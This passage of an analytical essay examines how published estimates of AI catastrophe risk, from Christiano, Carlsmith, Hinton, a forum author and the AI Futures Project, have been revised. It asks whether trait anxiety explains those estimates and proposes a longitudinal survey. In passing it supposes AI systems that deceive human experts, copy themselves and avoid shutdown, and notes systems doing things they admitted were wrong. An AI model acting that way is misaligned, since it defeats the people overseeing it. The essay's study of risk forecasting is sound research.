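| Forum author | 2025 | AI doom | Within our lifetimes | 3.38% | 37.5% from eleven premises, then a large correction |
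| | 2026 | Same | Same | 17.42% | 42.22% from the same premises, then a smaller correction |

Hinton's range stayed the same for two years, Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled, and the forum author's rose fivefold. Christiano's figure fell from 22% to about 10%, although he had become far more alarmed.

### A lower figure from a more worried person

Christiano's 22% estimate had no deadline, while his 10% estimate covers a single year. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano said that a hypothetical risk at some point in the future had become a severe one within 6 to 12 months. He also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano attributed the change to hundreds of mathematical results that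 OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and to a METR report on Anthropic.

It is less clear that Christiano's view of the danger itself has changed. In 2023, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one. In November 2026, he put it near 50% over three years if AI labs take no proactive steps, as EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports. The two conditions aren't identical, but the figures suggest that he mainly changed his mind about how soon the danger will arrive. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world close to the one he might have described in 2016.

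Christiano's old 22% could still be consistent with his current views. If the labs have a 44% chance of taking no steps, and the risk is negligible when they do take them, the overall risk is 0.44 × 50% = 22%. He would have to answer the 2023 question again to show whether his answer has changed.

In 2023 he also wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, perhaps 50% on one, 66% on the next and 33% on the one after. He said that new evidence sometimes explains the difference, but that normally the number is an imprecise expression of a belief that shifts from day to day. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

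This is one person's description of his own occasion noise, and he may have chosen the numbers loosely. But the distance from 33% to 66% is 0.6 on the base-10 log-odds scale, while Carlsmith's rise from 5% to 10% is only 0.32. If Carlsmith's answers varied as much as Christiano says his do, nobody could tell from two answers whether Carlsmith had changed his mind. One reader asked Christiano whether he could report the average or usual range of his daily figures instead of that day's figure. That would be a better measure, for the same reason that an average of several survey answers is better than a single answer.

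### From 3.38% to 17.42%

The forum author's estimate rose by 0.78 on the log-odds scale, more than Christiano's daily range, and the author published the calculation behind both figures. It uses eleven claims listed by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI doom and puts the risk at roughly 50%. They include that AGI isn't coming soon, that intelligence brings moral goodness, and that people can solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence. Anyone who rejects all eleven should expect doom, so the author estimated the chance that each claim is false and multiplied the results, which gave 37.5% in 2025 and 42.22% in 2026.

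The increase was small because the year's events gave reasons for both more and less concern. AI systems had become more intelligent but still did things that they admitted were wrong, so the author had less faith that intelligence brings moral goodness. But AI companies and governments had reacted to several alarming incidents that stopped short of catastrophe, so the author became more hopeful that people would spot a dangerous AI and stop it, and now gave this a 30% chance. The author had seen nothing to justify a substantial change on most of the other claims.

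In 2025, the author thought 37.5% was far too high and cut it for three reasons: people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world, superforecasters gave much lower figures, and AI developers and government officials, who know the most about the latest systems, did not seem alarmed. The combined adjustment divided the odds by about 17, lowering the estimate to 3.38%.

A year later, the author dropped the first and third reasons. Most failed prophecies had come from cranks and zealots, whereas the people warning about AI include leading researchers, so the author no longer considered the old failures much evidence about AI. The author also called it naive to have assumed from officials' silence that they had studied the danger and found it small. The author kept the superforecasters' forecast but cut its weight from 80% to 60%. Their median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was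 0.88%, so the new estimate was 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Most of the rise came from the new correction. Changing only the views on the eleven claims would have raised the estimate from 3.38% to 4.1%, while changing only the 2025 correction would have raised it to 15.5%. The new views account for between 5% and 13% of the 14-point rise, depending on which change is counted first.

The author called the 60% weight largely arbitrary and noted that one could also average the logarithms. The table shows the results of other choices applied to the same 42.22%.

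| Correction applied to 42.22% | Result |
|---|---|
| Divide the odds by 17, as in 2025 | 4.1% |
| 80% weight on superforecasters, average of log-odds | 2.1% |
| 60% weight on superforecasters, average of log-odds | 4.9% |
| 80% weight on superforecasters, plain average | 9.1% |
| 60% weight on superforecasters, plain average (the author's choice) | 17.4% |

A year of news about AI raised the uncorrected figure by about an eighth, but the choice of correction can change the result by a factor of eight. Someone who saw only the two published numbers would probably conclude that events in 2026 had made catastrophe seem much more likely.

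News also influenced the correction. The author trusted the superforecasters less partly because they had failed to foresee AI's gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI labs had also signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help slow development. But the author could already have doubted the comparison with failed prophecies in 2025, because those doubts did not depend on any news.

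Hinton similarly lowers his own impression to account for other people's views. If he stopped, his public estimate would rise from 10–20% to more than 50%, with no change in what he thinks about AI.

### Why public revisions don't give a rate

A rate of revision calculated from such cases would be far too high, because people announce changes and rarely announce that nothing has changed. When the streamer Destiny raised his P(doom) at the end of a debate with Shapira in February 2026, Shapira put the rise in the episode's title. He would have had little reason to put an unchanged number there. Some people do report little change, though. In September 2026, during the public alarm over AI, the developer of the speech generator 15.ai posted that their P(doom) of less than 1% hadn't changed much.

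Suppose that 20 of 100 people change their estimate a lot in a year, and ten of them post about it. Of the other 80, four post that their estimate hasn't changed. Ten of the 14 posts then report a change, so 71% of people seem to have changed their estimate when only 20% did. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know how often each group posts, and nobody knows that.

Revisions also come in clusters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects new forecasts of AI progress that Christiano, Patel, the AI Futures Project and others made after the same METR report. Mowshowitz thinks many of them were making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their work was going. Carlsmith warned about this pattern in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, the date of a revision doesn't reliably show when the evidence arrived.

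Figures also change as other people repeat them. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" became "about 10%" in a headline. On the log-odds scale, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%, so he may have meant something much lower or higher than 10%. In 2023, he gave 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and lists of P(doom) figures give it as 50%. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming powerful AI arrived very soon. The range he considered reasonable now circulates as his own P(doom) of 10–90%.

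Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The second figure could be a higher estimate, the top of the old range or an answer to a different question. Scribner was still quoting the range a year later.

Dates can also be wrong. One list dates DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg's estimate of 5 to 50% to May 2025, but he gave it in May 2011. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave an estimate of more than 80% in 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. A figure recalled after a change is weaker evidence than one written down at the time, as the survey after the 11 September attacks showed.

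### Jobs, audiences and camps

People who give a figure in public have reasons to keep or change it that are unrelated to the evidence. Carlsmith describes several from his own experience in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. When he changed jobs in November 2025, he thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. The company had agreed that he could write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. But he still expected some informal pressure, and he thought that daily contact with colleagues and a financial stake in the company could distort his actual views as well as what he said in public.

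Carlsmith also refused to promise that his views wouldn't move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something from them. If he published a lower estimate next year, an outsider could not tell whether he had learned something or adapted to his surroundings, and he might not be able to tell either. He did write down many of his main views before he joined, so others can at least compare them with his later ones.

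In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads an AI company, calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. That view gives him a reason to avoid very high figures in public, whatever he believes privately. An activist who wants governments to act has a reason to give high ones. The audience has also been much larger since September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes P(doom) as a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people, so a well-known person who revises a figure now has to expect headlines.

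Some of the pressure on people's estimates comes from others who give them. One LessWrong commenter complains that people with high estimates often recommend ignoring people with low ones, and vice versa, which makes it harder to leave one's camp. A participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that many others had treated the published estimates of around 10%, by Toby Ord and Carlsmith, as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to look even crazier by going higher. This participant's own estimate for extinction was 22% at the time and later "probably in the 30s", although the participant hadn't built a model lately.

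### Yudkowsky's objection

Lists of P(doom) give Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure as more than 95%, but he thinks people should stop trading such figures. In 2008, he advised against using a non-numerical procedure to produce what looks like a numerical probability. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote. More recently, he has argued that forcing intuitions into percentages can distort them. He proposes that people instead ask each other for the minimum policy necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, because the answers would show how they think things work.

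A reader who shares his doubts compares a P(doom) to an average. Two people whose data both average seven may seem to agree, though one has a list of sixes and eights and the other has zeros and fourteens. Similarly, two people who both say 20% could expect quite different futures. Exchanging figures may make them think they agree, when before they at least knew that they didn't know each other's views.

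Even rough figures expose large disagreements. After Christiano published his estimates in 2023, a reader put the risk at more than 95% unless society changed radically, while Christiano had put it at 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover. Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, but he rightly thought the gap reflected a real disagreement. The reader thought disaster was the default because building a powerful AI is easier than aligning one, and Christiano had not found the arguments for that convincing. Another reader, whose own figure was 80 to 90%, had assumed that Christiano's figure for a ruined future was nearer 20% than 50%, and discovered that their figures were closer than expected.

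Figures also let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction within 25 years therefore makes up at least three quarters of his probability of doom. A critic thought this share was far too high, even though the critic's own estimate of doom was 60%. Nobody could have raised that objection if Buterin had said only that he was somewhat worried.

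Yudkowsky's alternative, asking people for a policy, has problems too. Several readers pointed out that there may be no single policy that is both necessary and sufficient, and that most policies lower a risk without removing it. The answers would also be hard to compare from one year to the next.

His argument is stronger when applied to one person's estimates over time. Estimates made without calculation can vary from day to day, as Christiano says his do. Calculation doesn't solve this. The forum author calculated an estimate, and it still rose fivefold because the inputs were guesses and the last step was arbitrary. P(doom) figures can therefore distinguish 50% from 95%, but they don't reliably show whether someone at 10% has become slightly more worried.

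### A better way to record revisions

The AI Futures Project keeps a much better record of its forecasts than any individual who states a P(doom). At the start of the year it planned to update them roughly quarterly, and its posts show old and new forecasts side by side.

| Date | Milestone | Forecaster | Earlier median | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers | Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
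| | Same | Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers | Kokotajlo | about the end of 2028 | during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists four main changes behind its revision, and a reader can tell that the first three rest largely on data and the last mostly on judgement. The group switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added data from three new models. Kokotajlo and Lifland concluded that the length of coding task AI can handle doubles every 4 or 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length an AI would need to reach before it could replace all programmers, from three years of work to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him.

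The group also publishes when little has changed, as it did in August, which an individual would be unlikely to do. The August post clarified a vague definition. Some forecasters had been assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, and others hadn't thought much about it, so from then on all forecasts assumed development at full technical speed. The forecasters admitted that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing.

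Before the November update, the forecasters had given a probability to the evidence that prompted it. No public P(doom) revision in the table includes such a probability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. A surprise that large justifies a large revision but also suggests that the model was wrong, so the group published a list of possible mistakes along with the new dates. Mowshowitz, who thinks such an AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, can point to the exact entry he disagrees with.

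People misread revisions even when they are carefully logged. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post correcting common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Its milestones have also changed, from AI that replaces programmers to AI that replaces researchers, but the August forecasts covered both, which allows a direct comparison.

The log covers dates, not the risk of catastrophe. Kokotajlo gave a P(doom) of 70 to 80% in April 2025, but the updates don't track that figure. A log for catastrophe estimates would need one fixed question, answered on dates set in advance, with separate columns for the forecaster's figure before and after any correction for other people's views. The forum author's two entries would then have been 37.5% and 42.22% before correction, and 3.38% and 17.42% after.

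## What stability or instability implies about temperament as the source

A log of that kind would show how much a person's figure changes, but not where the figure comes from. People are tempted to infer the second from the first. If someone's estimate keeps changing, it seems that it can't express their temperament, because temperament hardly changes. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

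1. Temperament lasts for years.
2. A figure that comes mainly from temperament should therefore last for years too.
3. People's catastrophe estimates don't last.
4. So temperament isn't the main source of those estimates.

The first premise is fairly safe. Neuroticism scores taken ten years apart correlate at about 0.68, and some of the shortfall from 1 is noise in the questionnaires. The third premise is shakier, because nobody seems to have published a retest correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe. The nearest substitute is a correlation of roughly 0.43 between the judgments the same AI researchers made in 2016 and 2019 about the long-run effects of human-level AI. The second premise depends on the vague word "mainly", which a little algebra can make precise.

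### The largest share a trait could have

Let s be the share of the variance in people's answers that a trait explains, which is the square of the correlation between the trait and the answers. The remaining part of each answer reflects everything else, such as knowledge, mood and rounding. Let c be the correlation between that remaining part on one occasion and on the next. If the trait stays fixed and affects the answers equally strongly both times, the retest correlation is

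r = s + (1 − s) × c

The retest correlation is an upper limit on the share of variance in the answers that the trait explains, unless the other influences on the answers are negatively correlated between the two occasions. Pure noise is uncorrelated between occasions, and lasting knowledge is positively correlated. If the retest correlation is 0.36, the trait explains at most 36% of the variance, and its correlation with the answers is at most √0.36 = 0.6.

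Real traits change a little over time, which raises the limit. Among the medical students described earlier, neuroticism had a stability of 0.86 over two years after correction for noise. For a trait that stable, the largest possible share is r / 0.86.

| Retest correlation of the estimate | Largest share for a fixed trait | Largest correlation with a fixed trait | Largest correlation with a trait that has a stability of 0.86 |
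|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 9% | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 0.36 | 36% | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.43 | 43% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Temperament's true share of the variation in estimates is probably well below the limit set by the retest correlation, because people's knowledge and the arguments they accept also last. If the part of the answer that doesn't come from temperament correlates at 0.2 between occasions, a retest correlation of 0.36 means temperament accounts for only 20% of the variation.

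The limit would not hold if c were negative, which could happen if people remembered giving an alarming figure and gave a lower one next time. With c at −0.28, a trait could explain half the variance even though the retest correlation was 0.36. Ordinary noise doesn't make c negative, and there is no sign that many people adjust their answers this way.

The limit is also very loose. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) gave 298 Americans nine personality measures and a 12-statement questionnaire about AI. The strongest correlation between any of the nine and attitudes to AI was 0.22 in size. For the limit on temperament's correlation with catastrophe estimates to fall below 0.22, the retest correlation would have to be below 0.05, so low that people's first answers would barely predict their second ones. The instability found so far therefore counts against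 the extreme claim that temperament largely determines what a person says on a given day, but it is compatible with the modest influence that personality usually has on opinions.

### Noise, and the average of several answers

Temperament could be the source of people's estimates even if single answers are unstable, because noise in each answer can obscure a lasting trait. If single answers correlate at 0.3, the formula given earlier for the reliability of an average (the Spearman–Brown formula) gives the average of six answers a reliability of 6 × 0.3 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72. A trait that completely determined people's lasting level would then correlate at √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with one answer and at √0.72 ≈ 0.85 with the average of six.

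Stein and colleagues gave a German version of their questionnaire on AI attitudes to 150 students twice, about a month apart, and the total scores correlated at 0.80. Answers to the 12 individual statements were less consistent. The published figures imply that the statements correlated with one another at about 0.43 on average within one session, and that answers to a single statement could have correlated at as little as 0.38 a month apart. A researcher who had used only one statement could have concluded that the students had no settled attitude to AI. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that measures of risk preference with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one.

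Averaging preserves every lasting influence on a person's estimates, though, not just temperament. Someone who always reads "catastrophe" as including mass unemployment will have a high average too. If the six rounds cover a year of fast AI progress, the average also mixes the person's views from the start and end of that year.

Working out how much a trait contributes to lasting differences between people requires both the retest correlation and the trait's correlation with a single answer. The share of lasting differences the trait explains is its share of the variance in single answers divided by the retest correlation. Suppose the retest correlation is 0.36 and trait anxiety correlates at 0.3 with a single answer. Trait anxiety then explains 9% of the variance in single answers and 0.09 / 0.36 = 25% of the lasting differences. If it correlated at 0.6, it would explain 36% of the variance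 in single answers and all of the lasting differences. The same retest correlation is therefore consistent with trait anxiety being a minor influence on the lasting differences or a complete explanation of them.

### Anxiety that makes figures move

Anxious people may also react more strongly to news. Temperament would then produce instability, and the second premise would be false.

Suppose that in a quiet month everyone's estimate scatters around 5% for reasons unrelated to anxiety. The next month brings an alarming report, and anxious people raise their estimates while calm people don't. Anxiety could now explain half of the differences between people, up from none the month before, yet the retest correlation between the two months could still be zero. The limit assumes that the trait matters equally on both occasions. When it doesn't, the limit applies to √(s₁ × s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are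 the trait's shares on the two occasions, which is zero if either share is zero.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of psychiatric work on fears about AI, links dread of an AI catastrophe to a low tolerance of uncertainty and a habit of interpreting uncertain events in catastrophic terms. Public debates, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen the fear. In this account, a lasting disposition determines how a person responds when news prompts the fear. But the review is about distress rather than probability estimates, and a person can be distressed by a 2% risk of catastrophe or calm about a 20% one.

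The evidence on whether this happens with catastrophe estimates is limited and indirect. Augenblick and Rabin's forecasters showed that a tendency to overreact can last, but nobody measured their anxiety. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, newcomers to the topic changed their views more than people who knew it well, so a strong reaction can also come from hearing an argument for the first time.

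Some worried people also expect alarming news to lower their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 debate how particular events would change their figures. One member of the concerned group, whom they call Zoe, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 21%, but expected to lower it to 18% if a leading AI model showed by 2030 that it could keep deceiving human experts. Some concerned participants also expected to become less worried if evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Their reasons included that such a finding would trigger a policy response and would show that the evaluations work. Participants made these predictions in calm conditions, and the real event might frighten them more than they expect.

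If anxiety affects estimates through reactions to news, trait anxiety should predict how much a person's estimate varies over time, even if it doesn't predict the average. Researchers would have to measure that variation in log-odds. Estimates from two alarming months should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with estimates from a quiet month.

Passing anxiety could also drive a person's estimate, even if no trait did. Suppose that how anxious people feel today explains 40% of the variance in their answers, that today's anxiety correlates at 0.5 with next month's, and that nothing else in the answers lasts. The retest correlation would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so lasting anxiety could explain at most 20% of the variance, even though anxiety as a whole explained 40%. If people simply reported their current fear, we would therefore expect their estimates to be unstable.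 However, the mood experiments described earlier suggest that passing anxiety has a much smaller effect.

### Measured links between anxiety and views of AI

Retest correlations are an indirect way to look for an effect of temperament. A direct way is to correlate people's catastrophe estimates with their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. No published study seems to have done this, but several have come close.

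Stein and colleagues expected people high in neuroticism to have more negative attitudes to AI. The correlation was −0.07, which is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and would explain about half a percent of the variance. With 298 people, the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as −0.18, which would still explain only about 3%. Attitudes were more positive among agreeable people (0.22) and people high in openness to experience, meaning curiosity and a taste for new ideas (0.14). They were more negative among people prone to believing conspiracy theories (−0.22). However, the questionnaire covers AI in general, and someone can like using AI and still think it may end badly.

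Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023 about more extreme views of AI. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that people with less neuroticism tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably, as did people who were more agreeable, less lonely and more familiar with technology. This fits the idea that temperament matters, but the questions make it hard to interpret. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" (Hedrih 2026, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Someone who worries about most things will tend to agree with a sentence that begins "I worry", whatever probability of catastrophe they would give. The personality test also used only ten questions to measure five traits, and the noisy scores from such a short test would make a real link look weaker.

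Only one of these surveys, with 325 people, collected probabilities. Participants judged how plausible and likely they found scenarios in which an advanced AI deceives people. Among those who said they knew something about machine learning, these judgements were associated with the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism. The result suggests that personality can be related to such probabilities, but it is little evidence about worry, because these traits concern manipulation, callousness and vanity.

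*What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. reports an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans that measured their average concern across 16 issues, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons. Age, gender, education, income, politics, religion, self-rated knowledge of AI and a few similar characteristics together explained only 8% of the variance. Personality wasn't among them. Some of the other 92% could be temperament, but it also includes people's beliefs about AI and noise in their answers.

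### Whether a steady figure points to temperament

A steady figure doesn't show that temperament is its source either, though some argue that it does. A high retest correlation raises the maximum share of the variance that a trait could explain but sets no minimum, so with a correlation of 0.8 the share could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. In the study by Stein and colleagues, for example, attitudes to AI were steady over a month in the German sample, with a correlation of 0.80, and almost unrelated to neuroticism in the American one.

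One reader of the 2023 debate's results made a more careful version of this argument. The reader expected the concerned group to be higher in neuroticism and openness than the sceptics, and thought this could explain why neither side moved much in eight weeks. The two groups had mostly agreed about what would happen by 2030, so the explanation had to be something stable that affected estimates for 2100 but not short-range forecasts, and personality seemed to fit. The reader thought that when people are asked about something as abstract as extinction by 2100, they have little to go on except their general sense of how often strange and terrible things happen. People high in neuroticism tend to see the world as dangerous, and people high in openness are more willing to take strange ideas seriously.

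The Forecasting Research Institute observed that the sceptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated a lot by email, which suggested that they might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers of its report guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. The institute said it would like to study both traits.

Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so all of this is conjecture. The signs of conscientiousness also have a simpler explanation. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are used to careful forecasting, while the concerned group were specialists who may have had less time. Conscientiousness also has little to do with worry. If it explains the gap between the groups, either the sceptics gave low figures because they were careful, or careful people tend to become superforecasters, who tend to give low figures.

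Some of the groups' answers also don't fit the idea that they differ in how dangerous they find the world. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which someone deeply convinced that the world is safe would be unlikely to do. The sceptics' comments show that a low estimate needn't come from a calm person. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another saw no reason why the policy response should differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying.

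In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI catastrophe also tended to give high estimates for other disasters. A general sense of danger would explain this, but so would a habit of using larger numbers or a belief that governments handle every new danger badly.

### What else can keep a figure steady

Knowledge is the most obvious alternative to temperament as a source of stability. Someone who has read the main arguments and rejected half of them will probably reject the same half next year. Travis M. found that self-rated knowledge didn't predict how concerned people were, but knowledge could still make both worried and unworried people less likely to change their minds. Only ten of the 403 participants called themselves experts, so the survey also couldn't show much about people who know the subject well.

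General assumptions about how the world works last at least as long as knowledge. One example is the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments in the 2023 debate. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this may not be a difference in outlook. AI has never come close to wiping out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the past, whereas someone who expects a break with the past has to argue for it. Another reader asked whether the concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, the difference is part of their view of AI and can't explain it. The institute said it would like to investigate this.

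PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes research showing that convictions about humanity's ultimate fate affect how people respond to particular dangers. Some of these convictions are religious, and others concern nuclear weapons or the environment. People usually acquire them from a church, a movement or a family, and a calm person can hold them as firmly as an anxious one.

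A person's social circle can also hold their estimate in place. Both groups in the 2023 debate expected to learn from their peers' changes of mind. People may follow their peers out of social deference, or because they assume that peers whose reasoning they trust have seen new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely but didn't test it. Either way, someone's estimate could stay the same for years because their friends' estimates did, then change quickly when a new job gives them new peers.

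An estimate can also look steady if people remember and repeat the figure they gave last time. Asking again in a different format may reveal this, because a remembered "10%" is less useful to someone who has to choose among bins.

Finally, people who have defended a figure in public may be reluctant to give it up, though academic disputes suggest that this reluctance has limits. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed and 24% that they hadn't, while 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that both sides had moved towards the middle. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. Those who hadn't changed their views cited strong evidence for them, but they could have given that answer whether they were stubborn or correct.

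### A study that would tell the explanations apart

Separating these explanations would take a study in which about 200 people answer the same questions six times, at the start and after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. Four rounds are the minimum, and the extra two reduce the risk of unusable results. With 200 people, the study could detect a correlation of about 0.2 between trait anxiety and the average estimate, but detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take almost 800.

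Participants would complete a trait anxiety questionnaire on a day before the first round, so that questions about extinction couldn't affect their answers. In each round, they would first report how anxious they felt at that moment, because thinking about extinction might make them anxious. They would then estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 twice, once as a percentage and once as "1 in X" without examples, with other questions in between. Two answers on the same day make it possible to separate a passing state from measurement error.

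Participants would answer the same two questions about an unrelated disaster, such as an earthquake that kills a million people. In each round, they would also report what figure they thought they had given last time, whether they had stated a figure publicly, and whether they had changed jobs.

| Main source of the estimate | What trait anxiety predicts | Estimate on a person's more anxious days | Estimate for the earthquake |
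|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting temperament | A high average | Hardly changes | High in the same people |
| Temperament, through reactions to news | Large changes after AI news | Rises, mostly after AI news | Changes much less |
| Passing anxiety | Little | Rises | Rises on the same days |
| Knowledge or beliefs about AI | Little | Hardly changes | Largely unrelated |

The researchers should decide in advance what counts as the "main" source, and a reasonable standard is more than half of the lasting differences between people. If reliability is 0.72 for the average of six answers and 0.9 for the anxiety questionnaire, the two would have to correlate above √(0.5 × 0.72 × 0.9), or about 0.57. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that trait anxiety explains about 6% of the lasting differences.

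Even a correlation of 0.57 wouldn't prove that anxiety raises the estimate. Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may be anxious as a result, and may report that anxiety on a questionnaire about how they generally feel. Household panels that measured neuroticism before 2022 could help, because few members of the public were worrying about AI extinction then. If researchers asked the same people the AI question now, any link with the old scores would be hard to explain as an effect of fear of AI.

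As a cheaper first step, the institute could also send a personality questionnaire to its former participants. Personality traits are stable enough for the scores to be useful several years later. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 if most of them replied. Anonymised data from the 2023 debate are already public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* repository, so the institute would only have to add the scores for outsiders to analyse them. But most of the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned participants were recruited as such, so a personality difference between the groups could simply reflect their professions. Analysts would have to look for correlations within each group of 11, where only one above about 0.6 would be statistically significant.
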